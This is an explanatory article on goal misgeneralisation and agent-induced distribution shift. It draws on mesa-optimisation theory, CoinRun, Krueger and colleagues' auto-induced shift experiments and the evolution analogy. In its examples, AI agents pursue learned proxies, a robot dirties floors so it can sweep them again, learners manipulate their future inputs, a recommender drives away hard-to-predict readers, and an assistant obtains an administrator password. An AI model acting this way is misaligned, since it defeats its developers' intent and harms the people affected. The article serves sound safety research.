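# Agent-induced distribution shift: when a learner's own capabilities create the environment its proxies fail in

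## Proxies, outer optimisers and distribution shift

Agent-induced distribution shift is a change in the situations an agent meets that would not have happened if the agent had kept behaving as before. AI safety researchers worry about a form of it in which a system learns to behave well in the situations its developers put it in, but its growing capability then brings about situations where what it learned to pursue no longer serves the purpose of the training. The usual comparison is with human appetites, which natural selection suited to a world of scarce food. People still have those appetites, but now live near sweet shops that other people built.

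### How a learner comes to pursue a proxy

An optimiser is a process that searches among possibilities for ones that score well. An outer optimiser selects or adjusts a learner against some criterion. Natural selection selects among animals that vary, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI, repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, in whatever direction improves the network's score on its training task.

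Neither process writes a goal into the learner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, started from the difference between what a process has optimised a system to do and what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would. The cap searches for nothing. Some learners, though, do search among possible plans for good ones, and then there are two criteria to keep apart: the one that scores the learner, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, and the one by which the learner scores its own plans, which they call the mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below"). For a learner that plans perfectly they write the relation like this:

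$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. The outer optimiser picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the behaviour it produces, so two learners that behave identically get the same score even if their aims differ.

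In their toy example, an agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward until the agent is put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Reaching red things is a proxy, meaning something the learner pursues that went along with the criterion in the situations that shaped it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the point more generally. Two settings of the weights can do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training arrives at depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the model's inductive biases, its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others.

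Hubinger and colleagues think the proxy often has an advantage over the criterion because it takes less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. The proxy is also shorter to specify. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed, so a brain aimed directly at genetic success would have needed a built-in model of heredity, whereas they could sense food and pain directly. The argument is theoretical, and it requires a fairly stable link between proxy and criterion, because otherwise pursuing the proxy would not have served the criterion in the first place.

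The taste for sweetness meets that condition well. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, attribute its general appeal to what sugar signals in nature, which is that a food contains calories and is probably not poisonous. The natural sources were mostly fruit and honey. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) cites evidence that most newborn mammals, including humans, like sweetness. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, write the drive as an if-then rule that says to eat sweet-tasting food immediately if there is any. The rule doesn't refer to calories or descendants, but it worked while food was scarce and sweet things were ripe fruit.

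Several inventions have since weakened the link between sweetness and what it used to signal. Refined sugar provides concentrations of sweetness that, apart from honey, human diets lacked until recently. Artificial sweeteners, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025) describes, provide the taste without the calories. Sweetness can also fail as a sign of safety. Reed and McDaniel note that ethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze, is both sweet and poisonous, and accounts for a large share of fatal accidental poisonings in dogs. The attraction to sweetness is only a tendency, since some people like a drink less once it passes a certain sweetness, while others never find one too sweet. Harm to health also does not necessarily mean fewer descendants, and whether modern humans do badly by the standard of natural selection is disputed.

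### CoinRun

The best-known machine example is the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a program generates new levels. The agent sees the screen as pixels, starts at the left, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 0. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

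At test time the experimenters placed the coin at random. The agent still ran the level skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. It could have learned either to go right or to go to the end wall, so the team built levels whose end wall it could walk through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so it had learned to go right. The system's critic, which estimates how good each position is, gave its highest scores to the spot just before the wall, so the same reward had produced different proxies in the agent's behaviour and in its critic.

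Even agents that had only seen the coin at the far end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so the coin had some effect on their behaviour. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, and more such levels reduced it further.

It is hard to predict which proxy a learner will pick up. In a maze experiment in the same paper, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents tended to follow shape instead. The study trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then tested them on 276 pairings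 of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the held-out pairings. Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second, even where the second stage did not reward them. These were small networks in small mazes, but they show that behaviour can be orderly even where training never scored it. This is why a failed proxy is worse than a malfunction, since the agent can pursue the wrong thing systematically.

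Varying the training environments can do less to prevent agents from pursuing proxies than the 2% result suggests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied environments, a standard technique, still pursued proxies. Methods that train more on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score did better, though not in every case.

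### State distributions, and how they shift

A state is the situation an agent is in at a given moment, and a state distribution records how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. Over an episode of T steps it can be written

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

which is the chance of finding the agent in state s at a step picked at random. The environment fixes where the agent starts and what follows from each action; the policy fixes which actions it takes. An agent that always runs right spends little time at the left of the level, whatever the level contains.

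Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learner was shaped in and those it now meets. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts such shifts by what changes: the starting states, the way the environment responds to actions, the rewards, the observations, or the implementation of the policy. In CoinRun, the experimenters, not the agent, caused the shift by moving the coin, which changed the layout of the levels.

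In the formula, changing π also changes d, even if the environment stays the same. Langosco and colleagues note that this happens in ordinary reinforcement learning, where every update to the policy also shifts the distribution it trains on. The shift usually does little damage, because the reward function still scores what the agent does in the new states and the next update can take account of it. It becomes a problem when the agent reaches new states after the scoring has stopped, or does harm there before an update can change its behaviour.

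### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from loss of competence. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still navigated well, but it followed its new partner and accumulated negative reward, which it could observe as it went. Its score was lower than the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually have got by doing nothing or acting at random.

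Competence can make the second failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one internal model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. Improving the world model should make the agent less likely to blunder in a new setting. But if its model of what is rewarded is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

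The two standard definitions of goal misgeneralisation differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, one that treats the agent as pursuing some reward and one that treats it as a device running a fixed policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first explains the path better and the agent's reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never say how low. Shah and colleagues also require the learner to have the abilities that the intended goal calls for in the new setting, which rules out incompetence as the explanation. Their definition does not require any inner representation of a goal. CoinRun qualifies on behaviour alone, and Langosco and colleagues state explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-objective.

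A wrongly specified reward is a different fault, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right and the agent scores badly on it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. If the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin but had rewarded it for touching the end wall, an agent that touched the wall would have earned the full reward, and the mistake would have been the designers'. In work on reward hacking, "proxy" means the flawed reward the designers wrote down, whereas in work on goal misgeneralisation it means something the learner came to pursue by itself.

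### Evolution as the comparison

In the biological case the criterion is genetic fitness. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, call the basic version absolute fitness, which is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to produce over a life cycle. They count many other versions, each suited to a different kind of model. Inclusive fitness widens the measure to relatives, who carry some of the same genes. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe it as covering the effects of an individual's traits on its own number of offspring and on the offspring of others, with the effects on others weighted by relatedness, r, which is one-half for full siblings. Selection then favours a sacrifice in which the actor loses c offspring and a relative gains b offspring whenever br > c. Organisms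 come to look as if designed to maximise this quantity, though none of them has to calculate it.

Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison to introduce their terms. Evolution is the base optimiser, and fitness is roughly its objective. Human brains are themselves optimisers, and they care about food, company and sex, with little regard for how common their alleles (variants of a gene) become. Because brains can plan, humans do things that selection never tested, and some of these, such as deciding not to have children, may turn out very badly by evolution's standard. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny" and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. The paper itself contains at least one disanalogy, which is that selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient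 descent sets a network's weights individually.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in 2007, in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, that taste buds still do what they did fifty thousand years ago, although the food around them has changed. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute emphasised that humans still don't pursue inclusive fitness, even though they can reason about it. Apes, which cannot, eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Humans invent condoms, and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares expects AI to go the same way at what he calls a "sharp left turn", when systems begin to work well far outside their training, in domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He argues that systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately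 from many different tasks, but that nothing comparable draws their goals towards those their developers wanted. He concedes that human developers have better chances than natural selection had, because they can see the difficulty coming. He later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they could make Oreos.

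In Soares's account, the ability that exposes the gap between proxy and objective also changes the world. The learner itself produced the Oreos in his example, whereas the blue doors in the maze and the moved coin in CoinRun came from outside. Hubinger and colleagues also give a small example, a cleaning robot whose proxy is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. If the robot can scatter the dust again, it will, and from then on it will be sweeping floors it dirtied itself. Shah and colleagues were the first to study goal misgeneralisation under agent-induced shifts, in small simulated worlds.

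The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix because the experimenters knew the coin could lie elsewhere and could generate levels in which it did. Natural selection could not act on how foragers responded to ice cream, because there was none until some of their descendants learned to make it. An AI developer may be in either position, or somewhere between the two. If the learner itself produces the new situations, its trainers might try to predict those situations and include them in training. Or they might keep training the system once it is in use, and correct it as its proxies fail.

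## When a shift counts as caused by the agent

One test of whether a shift is agent-induced is to compare what actually happened after training with an imagined history in which the agent kept the policy it had when training ended. In the actual history, the agent grew more capable and changed how it acted. Everything that doesn't depend on the agent is the same in both. The agent caused any new situations that occur only in the actual history.

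The second run holds the policy fixed, but the agent's movements can still vary. A robot that has always braked on ice will brake more often in a hard winter under the same policy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a similar example of a shift the learner did not cause, in which a crash-prediction algorithm is trained on summer data and then used when the roads are snowy. The snow would have fallen anyway, so the shift is external.

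### A worked example

The state distribution depends on both the policy and the environment, so d(π, E) denotes the share of time an agent with policy π spends in a given situation in environment E. Suppose a delivery robot learned its job mostly on side streets, in a town with few trams. It learned to stand still when a vehicle came towards it, which kept it safe because cars steered round it. Trams can't steer, so in this example d(π, E) measures the share of time the robot spends on roads with tram tracks.

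Under its old policy the robot spends 10% of its time on main roads. As it gets better at coping with traffic, this rises to 60%. Meanwhile the share of main road with tram tracks rises from 5% to 50%. If the robot is equally likely to be on any stretch of main road, multiplying the two percentages gives its exposure to trams:

| | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.5% | 5% |
| New policy | 3% | 30% |

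Exposure has risen by 29.5 percentage points. The new policy alone would have added 2.5 points, and the new tracks alone 4.5. The other 22.5 come from the interaction between them, because the robot moved onto the main roads and the new tracks were laid there.

How much of the rise the robot induced depends on why the town laid the tracks. If the council had always planned to, a robot with the old policy would have ended up at 5%, so the robot's change of policy accounts for 25 points. If the council laid them because robot deliveries had cleared the roads of cars, the old policy would have left the town as it was, and the robot induced all 29.5. In symbols, let E₀ be the training environment, π₀ and π₁ the old and new policies, and E(π) the environment that results when the agent follows π from the start:

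$$d(\pi_1,E(\pi_1)) - d(\pi_0,E_0) = \underbrace{d(\pi_1,E(\pi_1)) - d(\pi_0,E(\pi_0))}_{\text{agent-induced}} + \underbrace{d(\pi_0,E(\pi_0)) - d(\pi_0,E_0)}_{\text{would have happened anyway}}$$

This attributes the interaction to the agent, since it would have vanished without the new policy. But it would also have vanished without the tracks. If the council acted independently, the same test gives 27 points for the council, and adding the agent's 25 makes 52, far more than the total shift of 29.5. The test measures how much difference each cause made, so its results can't be treated as shares of the shift.

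Whether a shift counts as caused by the agent also depends on the baseline. Krueger and colleagues compare the real world with one in which the learner is absent. By that baseline, if the robot's wheels wear ruts in a park path, the robot caused them. If the baseline is instead a world in which the robot kept its old policy, it didn't cause the ruts, provided the old policy would have worn the same ones. Such ruts still aren't external, because a different policy could have avoided them. The old policy is nonetheless the better baseline for studying the effects of growing capability.

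*Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) measures the learner's effect one step at a time. The environment's next state depends on its present state, the learner's action and outside influences, and Zaichyk compares it with the state that would have followed had the learner not acted at that step. The distance the environment moves is then at most the sum of an outside part, a part that responds to the action, and a remainder bounded by the square of the action's size. But each comparison starts from the world as it is at that step. Tracks laid because of the robot would count as its effect in the year they were built and as part of the background after that. To explain why a drive fails long after the world changed, the comparison has to start at the beginning.

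### Reach, alteration and knowledge

An agent can bring about new situations by reaching parts of the world that it couldn't reach before, as a robot does when it learns to climb stairs and gets to the upper floors. It can also make lasting changes to the world, as humans did to the land by farming. Or it can gain options through knowledge alone, as humans did with forms of contraception that require only an understanding of how conception works. Similarly, an office assistant program that works out an administrator's password sees the same login screen as before, but it can now log in as the administrator. It could not do this in training, so training never tested whether it would refrain.

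Biologists draw similar distinctions within niche construction, the process by which organisms change the selection pressures on themselves. Aaby and Ramsey (2022), in *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, distinguish changes in an organism's relations to its surroundings, in the surroundings themselves, and in the organism. A deer that climbs a mountain to graze on alpine grass changes only its relation to the grass, while beavers that dam a river change the river. A lion becomes able to bring down healthy adult wildebeest as it matures, though the herd has not changed. These three kinds match the three routes closely but not exactly, because the lion gains largely size and strength, and mice that huddle for warmth change their relations to one another without reaching anywhere new.

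The line between reach and alteration depends on what the description of a state includes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that any environment whose rules change over time is equivalent to one with fixed rules and a larger state, part of which the agent can't observe. On that description, the beaver moves from a state with no dam to a state with a dam, which the rules always allowed, so it doesn't change the world.

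The two cases still differ in practice if the agent goes back to its old policy. If the delivery robot had only changed its route, its exposure to trams would fall back to 0.5%, but if its deliveries had led the town to lay tracks, exposure would fall only to 5%. Knowledge is a mixed case because restoring a model's old weights removes what it had learned in the newer ones, but not what it has written down or told people.

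Greater capability widens all three routes, and the agent's goal need not change at all. Let A₀ be the options the agent had in training, A₁ the larger set it has later, and V the score its proxy gives each option. Then

$$\max_{a \in A_1} V(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in A_0} V(a)$$

because every old option is still there. If the best-scoring option is one of the new ones, an agent that chooses well by its proxy will take it. A forager who likes the sweetest food available chooses honey over fruit, and syrup over honey once she can make syrup. Her taste is the same throughout, but selection tested it only against fruit and honey.

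Having more options does not necessarily lead an agent into more new situations. Aaby and Ramsey note that organisms also act to counter changes in their surroundings, and a capable agent could do the same. Zaichyk points out that some policies reduce how much the environment changes at each step, while policies that respond to passing fluctuations keep it changing. However, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to a policy once it is in use, so stronger policies may cause larger shifts. This argument is theoretical, and how far it holds will depend on what the policy does.

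### How current taxonomies treat the cause

Recent classifications of shift in reinforcement learning mostly do not address who caused it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* classifies shifts by what changes and when, either between training and use or during continuing interaction. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) also classifies by component and timing, and adds the evidence from which the agent could notice the change. A developer could classify a shift fully under either scheme without learning whether the agent caused it.

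*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* classifies changes in an environment by their cause. A change is passive if it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, active if it does, and hybrid if it has both kinds of cause. Its authors found that the clear majority of experiments used passive change, although hybrid change seemed to them the most like real applications.

The word "endogenous" can mislead because papers define it differently. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a shift endogenous if it results from the use of a predictive model, so an ageing population is an exogenous shift for a hospital's model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses the word for any change in how one variable in a system affects another. In that sense, a new tax law is an endogenous change in the relation between income and tax, even if no model helped cause it.

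### Shift as a side effect and as a means

Unlike a beaver, which gains from its pond, the delivery robot gained nothing from the tram tracks. Biologists include both sorts of effect in niche construction. *Why is niche construction contentious?* gives birds' nests as an example of an evolved construction and plant litter as an example of a by-product. The distinction matters in machine learning because when a change to the world raises the learner's score, training can strengthen the behaviour that caused it.

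Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner causes distribution shift. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. They don't regard all such shifts as bad. A good collision-warning system makes its own predictions false because drivers brake when warned.

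Their simplest test is a prediction task with no inputs. In each round the learner predicts two numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected loss by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by σ² in the next, where σ² is the first number's usual variance. If σ² is larger than 0.25, doing this reduces the total loss over time. The learner passes the test if it keeps predicting zero anyway.

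Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because gradient descent reduces the error in the present round and the effect on the first number comes later. The team then added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. The method was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at set intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, yet learners now often failed the test, especially in large populations with short intervals. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 could have a lower error at the comparison, and the outer process would then copy it.

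In a second test, a reinforcement learning agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperated therefore earned zero per round, while one that always defected lost half a point. The training algorithm gave no weight to future rewards, so the agent was meant to defect. Agents did defect without population-based training, but many learned to cooperate when the team added it.

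Cooperation appeared even when the outer process compared learners after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer process also relied on a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is collecting the benefit. Two control experiments support this account. When the outer process maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation emerged only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with no outer process and no weight on the future. However, this failure required a chosen starting state and an artificial first memory, and without an initialisation of this kind the agent always learned to defect.

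As a remedy, the team rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that the next learner benefited from any sacrifice. This brought behaviour close to normal in both tests, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing readers a topic increased their interest in it and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed its audience faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above about 60%, and weaker learners caused less shift than they did under ordinary training.

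The simulation was crude and the researchers built the shift into it, so it provides little evidence about the size of such effects on real platforms. The tests do establish that changing how learners are selected can reveal an incentive even if the reward stays the same. The failures in these tests are closer to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralisation, since a learner that fails scores well on what its designers measured. But an agent can also change the world to satisfy a proxy it learned by itself, like the cleaning robot that scatters dust so that it can sweep again.

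### Hard cases

A pandemic that empties the roads is external to the delivery robot, because the robot would have met it under any policy, but what the robot then encounters still depends on where it goes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies models whose predictions change what they predict, starts from the observation that real shifts are rarely purely self-caused. It combines a self-caused part and an outside part, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set their relative strength. This works when the two parts add together, but in the tram example they multiply, so a single weight would hide most of what happened. Whether a shift is external also depends on who counts as the agent. If the agent is humanity, whose travel spreads disease, the pandemic is no longer wholly external.

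The same problem arises when earlier generations built the environment. Someone born in a city today would find sweet shops there whatever she did, so the shops are external to her but agent-induced for the human lineage. Biologists speak of ecological inheritance, which Uller and Helanterä (2017) trace to a 1988 definition covering organisms that meet selection pressures altered by their parents or other ancestors. The counterfactual gives a clear answer only once we specify the agent and the starting date. The lineage is the right unit for asking whether the kind of creature that selection shaped went on to produce the conditions its drives fail in. The same choice between individual and lineage arises for an AI model that works with software written by its predecessors.

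It is harder to tell whether an agent caused a shift when many agents change the environment together. Suppose ten firms run delivery robots, and any eight of the fleets would have cleared enough traffic for the council to lay its tracks. The council would still have laid them if any one firm had kept its old policy, so no firm counts as a cause when the test is applied to each separately. When the test is applied to all ten at once, they count as the cause together. If the council would have acted only with all ten fleets on the road, each firm counts as a cause on its own. For copies of one AI model, the test should be applied to their shared policy, because a single update changes them all.

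*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) treats other agents' responses to a controller's new policy as a shift that the controller caused. This fits the counterfactual, since they would not have responded this way if the policy had stayed the same. But *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* points out that, to one learner among many, the others' learning looks like a changing environment. The learner caused only part of that change.

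There is disagreement over whether an agent causes a shift by moving into a region that already existed. *A Unified Taxonomy* doesn't count this as distributional shift if the agent got there through learning alone, because the rules that generate states, observations and rewards haven't changed. Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues (2022), in *How Individualized Niches Arise*, similarly reserve "niche construction" for changes an organism makes to its environment, and call the selection of an environment "niche choice". They accept that the two can be hard to separate, since an animal that joins a group also changes the group. These distinctions help identify which part of a system changed, but relocation has to count when the subject is proxy failure, because a drive that worked in the old region may not work in the new one. The agent induced the shift if it moved because its policy changed,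 but the shift was external if somebody carried it there, even though the drive may fail in the same way.

It is sometimes unclear what would have happened if the agent had not learned. If a delivery robot had not learned to use main roads, its owner might have bought another that could. Holding the robot's old policy fixed for ten years means assuming that the owner would have tolerated its limits, and different assumptions about the owner give different answers about whether the robot caused the shift.

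Even when there is a definite answer to whether the agent caused a shift, the data may not reveal it. Zaichyk proves that some effects of drift can't be reliably identified from a learner's performance record alone. *A Unified Taxonomy* describes an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, and later only 30% of the time. By then its camera image is mirrored, so it sees "left" equally often in both periods, and the change can escape notice. The paper leaves open how to identify an unknown source of shift from observed data. Researchers can rerun a simulated environment with the old policy and compare, but they can't rerun human history, so there they have to rely on evidence about what people changed and when.

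## Whether humans have diverged from genetic fitness

The comparison between AI and evolution starts from the premise that human drives no longer serve genetic fitness. If they still serve it, there is no failure for a new environment to explain. People who defend the premise usually mention contraception and small families, but they use them to support four different claims:

- Humans do not consciously aim at fitness.
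- Individuals act against their own fitness, leaving fewer descendants than they could.
- Populations have too few children to replace themselves.
- The human species has failed by natural selection's measure.

The claim that humans have diverged from genetic fitness can mean that they don't aim at fitness, that they have fewer children than they could raise, that their population is shrinking, or that they are less numerous than they were early in their history. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A deer does not aim at fitness, but it may still leave as many descendants as any deer in its place could. In a growing population, everyone may be having fewer children than they could raise. A herd in a drying valley can shrink even though each animal rears as many young as the grass allows. A species may begin to shrink only after it has become ten thousand times more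 numerous.

### What people aim at

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares defends the claim that humans don't aim to maximize genetic fitness, mostly by imagining offers. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of art and scenery with a module that is better at working out where to find food and safety, and to adjust your appeal to mates so that you lose nothing there. Soares would refuse this offer, though someone who cared only about fitness would accept it. He would also refuse to be killed so that his atoms could be made into a machine for spreading his genes. He adds that parents would probably still love their children even if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

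Ignorance of inclusive genetic fitness can't fully explain why people don't pursue it. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. But many people now know the concept and know that donating sperm or eggs would score highly by it, and most of them still don't donate.

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, objects that this standard is too strict. Cannell argues that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin was explicitly pursuing fitness, as far as anyone could without modern genetics. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, Cannell adds that a brain running on 20 watts can only use proxies. Cannell also mentions men who commit crimes to father more children by sperm donation. TekhneMakre agrees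 that such men mostly count as pursuing fitness, but thinks there are very few of them.

This disagreement is partly about what "explicitly" means, and the premise doesn't depend on it. The CoinRun agent collected coins throughout training although it had mostly learned to move right. Human drives could likewise serve fitness well without anyone aiming at it, so the claim about aims doesn't settle whether those drives still serve fitness.

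### Whether there is a fixed standard

Those who say that people act against their fitness assume that selection shaped people for fitness. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects that assumption. Pale peppered moths were once the norm in England because birds found them harder to see. When soot blackened some cities, dark moths were better camouflaged and became more common, and when the air cleared, pale moths became the norm again. Sotala concludes that selection favoured paleness, then darkness, then paleness again, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each.

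Suppose a breeder wants pale moths and starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version. All the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, each pale copy leaves an average of 45 copies and each dark copy 32.5. The pale share rises to 67.5%. The two averages are the fitnesses of the pale and dark versions, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths, not for fitness.

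One reply to Sotala accepts that the breeder could have chosen the preferred colour at random, but denies that selection in the wild was equally arbitrary. Dark moths spread in sooty cities and pale moths spread elsewhere, in both cases because their colour helped them survive and reproduce. It is therefore reasonable to treat survival and reproduction as the standard. I think this reply refutes the claim that there was no standard at all, but not Sotala's further point that selection never trained human minds on a single goal. Selection gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, along with desires that have little to do with children.

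In the discussion that followed, Sotala accepted a weak argument but rejected a strong one. The weak argument is that a drive persists even if its effects on fitness change, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may stop serving that goal in another. The strong argument is that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what selection favoured, so developers have reason to expect an equally drastic failure in AI. Sotala's objection was that most people still want children and look after the ones they have.

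### Whether small families cost descendants

People limited how many children they had long before modern contraception. According to an anthropology book on childhood that Sotala quotes, the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed roughly a fifth of their children, and 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers have small families because children are a burden when travelling, while farmers have larger ones because their children can work. Sotala therefore thinks people still weigh children against other things much as they always did, and cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

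That shows the drives have persisted, but not that they still have the same results. A forager who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by giving birth to fewer. Whether a small family has the same advantage today depends on how many grandchildren the parents end up with.

Biologists call this the trade-off between quantity and quality, where quality means the offspring's ability to survive and reproduce. There is good evidence for it in past populations. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used two centuries of genealogies and found that each additional sibling reduced a person's average lifespan and reproduction. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a trade-off among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*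 (2014) follows the descendants of early settlers in Quebec for four generations, using the partly random delay between marriage and first birth to indicate a couple's fertility. More fertile couples had more children, but couples of intermediate fertility had the most descendants in the long run.

Small modern families might therefore be a good strategy for leaving descendants. On this "adaptive" hypothesis, parents with few children can make each of them richer, and the advantage passes down until the family has more descendants than it would otherwise have had. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit births for their sake, because both used to be closely linked to having children who survived and reproduced. Now nearly all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, so the same striving reduces births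 without producing more descendants later. If Kaplan is right, status is a failed proxy, like sweetness.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about grandchildren and great-grandchildren. A couple with two children needs twice as many grandchildren per child as a couple with four to end up with the same total. For a long time, few researchers checked whether anything like this happens in rich countries. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that behavioural ecologists studied these countries less partly because low birth rates and frequent childlessness led them to assume that people there were not maximising fitness.

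Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had the data to check. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, together with all their registered descendants up to 2009. Some of those descendants were still children or had not finished having children, so the team estimated how many more each would have at Swedish birth and death rates for 2009. It then weighted that number by relatedness:

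$$F_i = \sum_{j} r_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here F is the estimated long-term fitness of person i, r is the relatedness of a living descendant j to i, and v is the number of further children j can expect. A grandchild who can expect two more children adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the total.

Small families made descendants better off. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. Some of the advantage lasted into their children's and grandchildren's generations, and it was largest in families that were already well off. But this advantage did not lead to more descendants. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) summarises the effect on reproduction after the first generation as zero or,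 if anything, negative. The number of children people had strongly predicted their long-term fitness.

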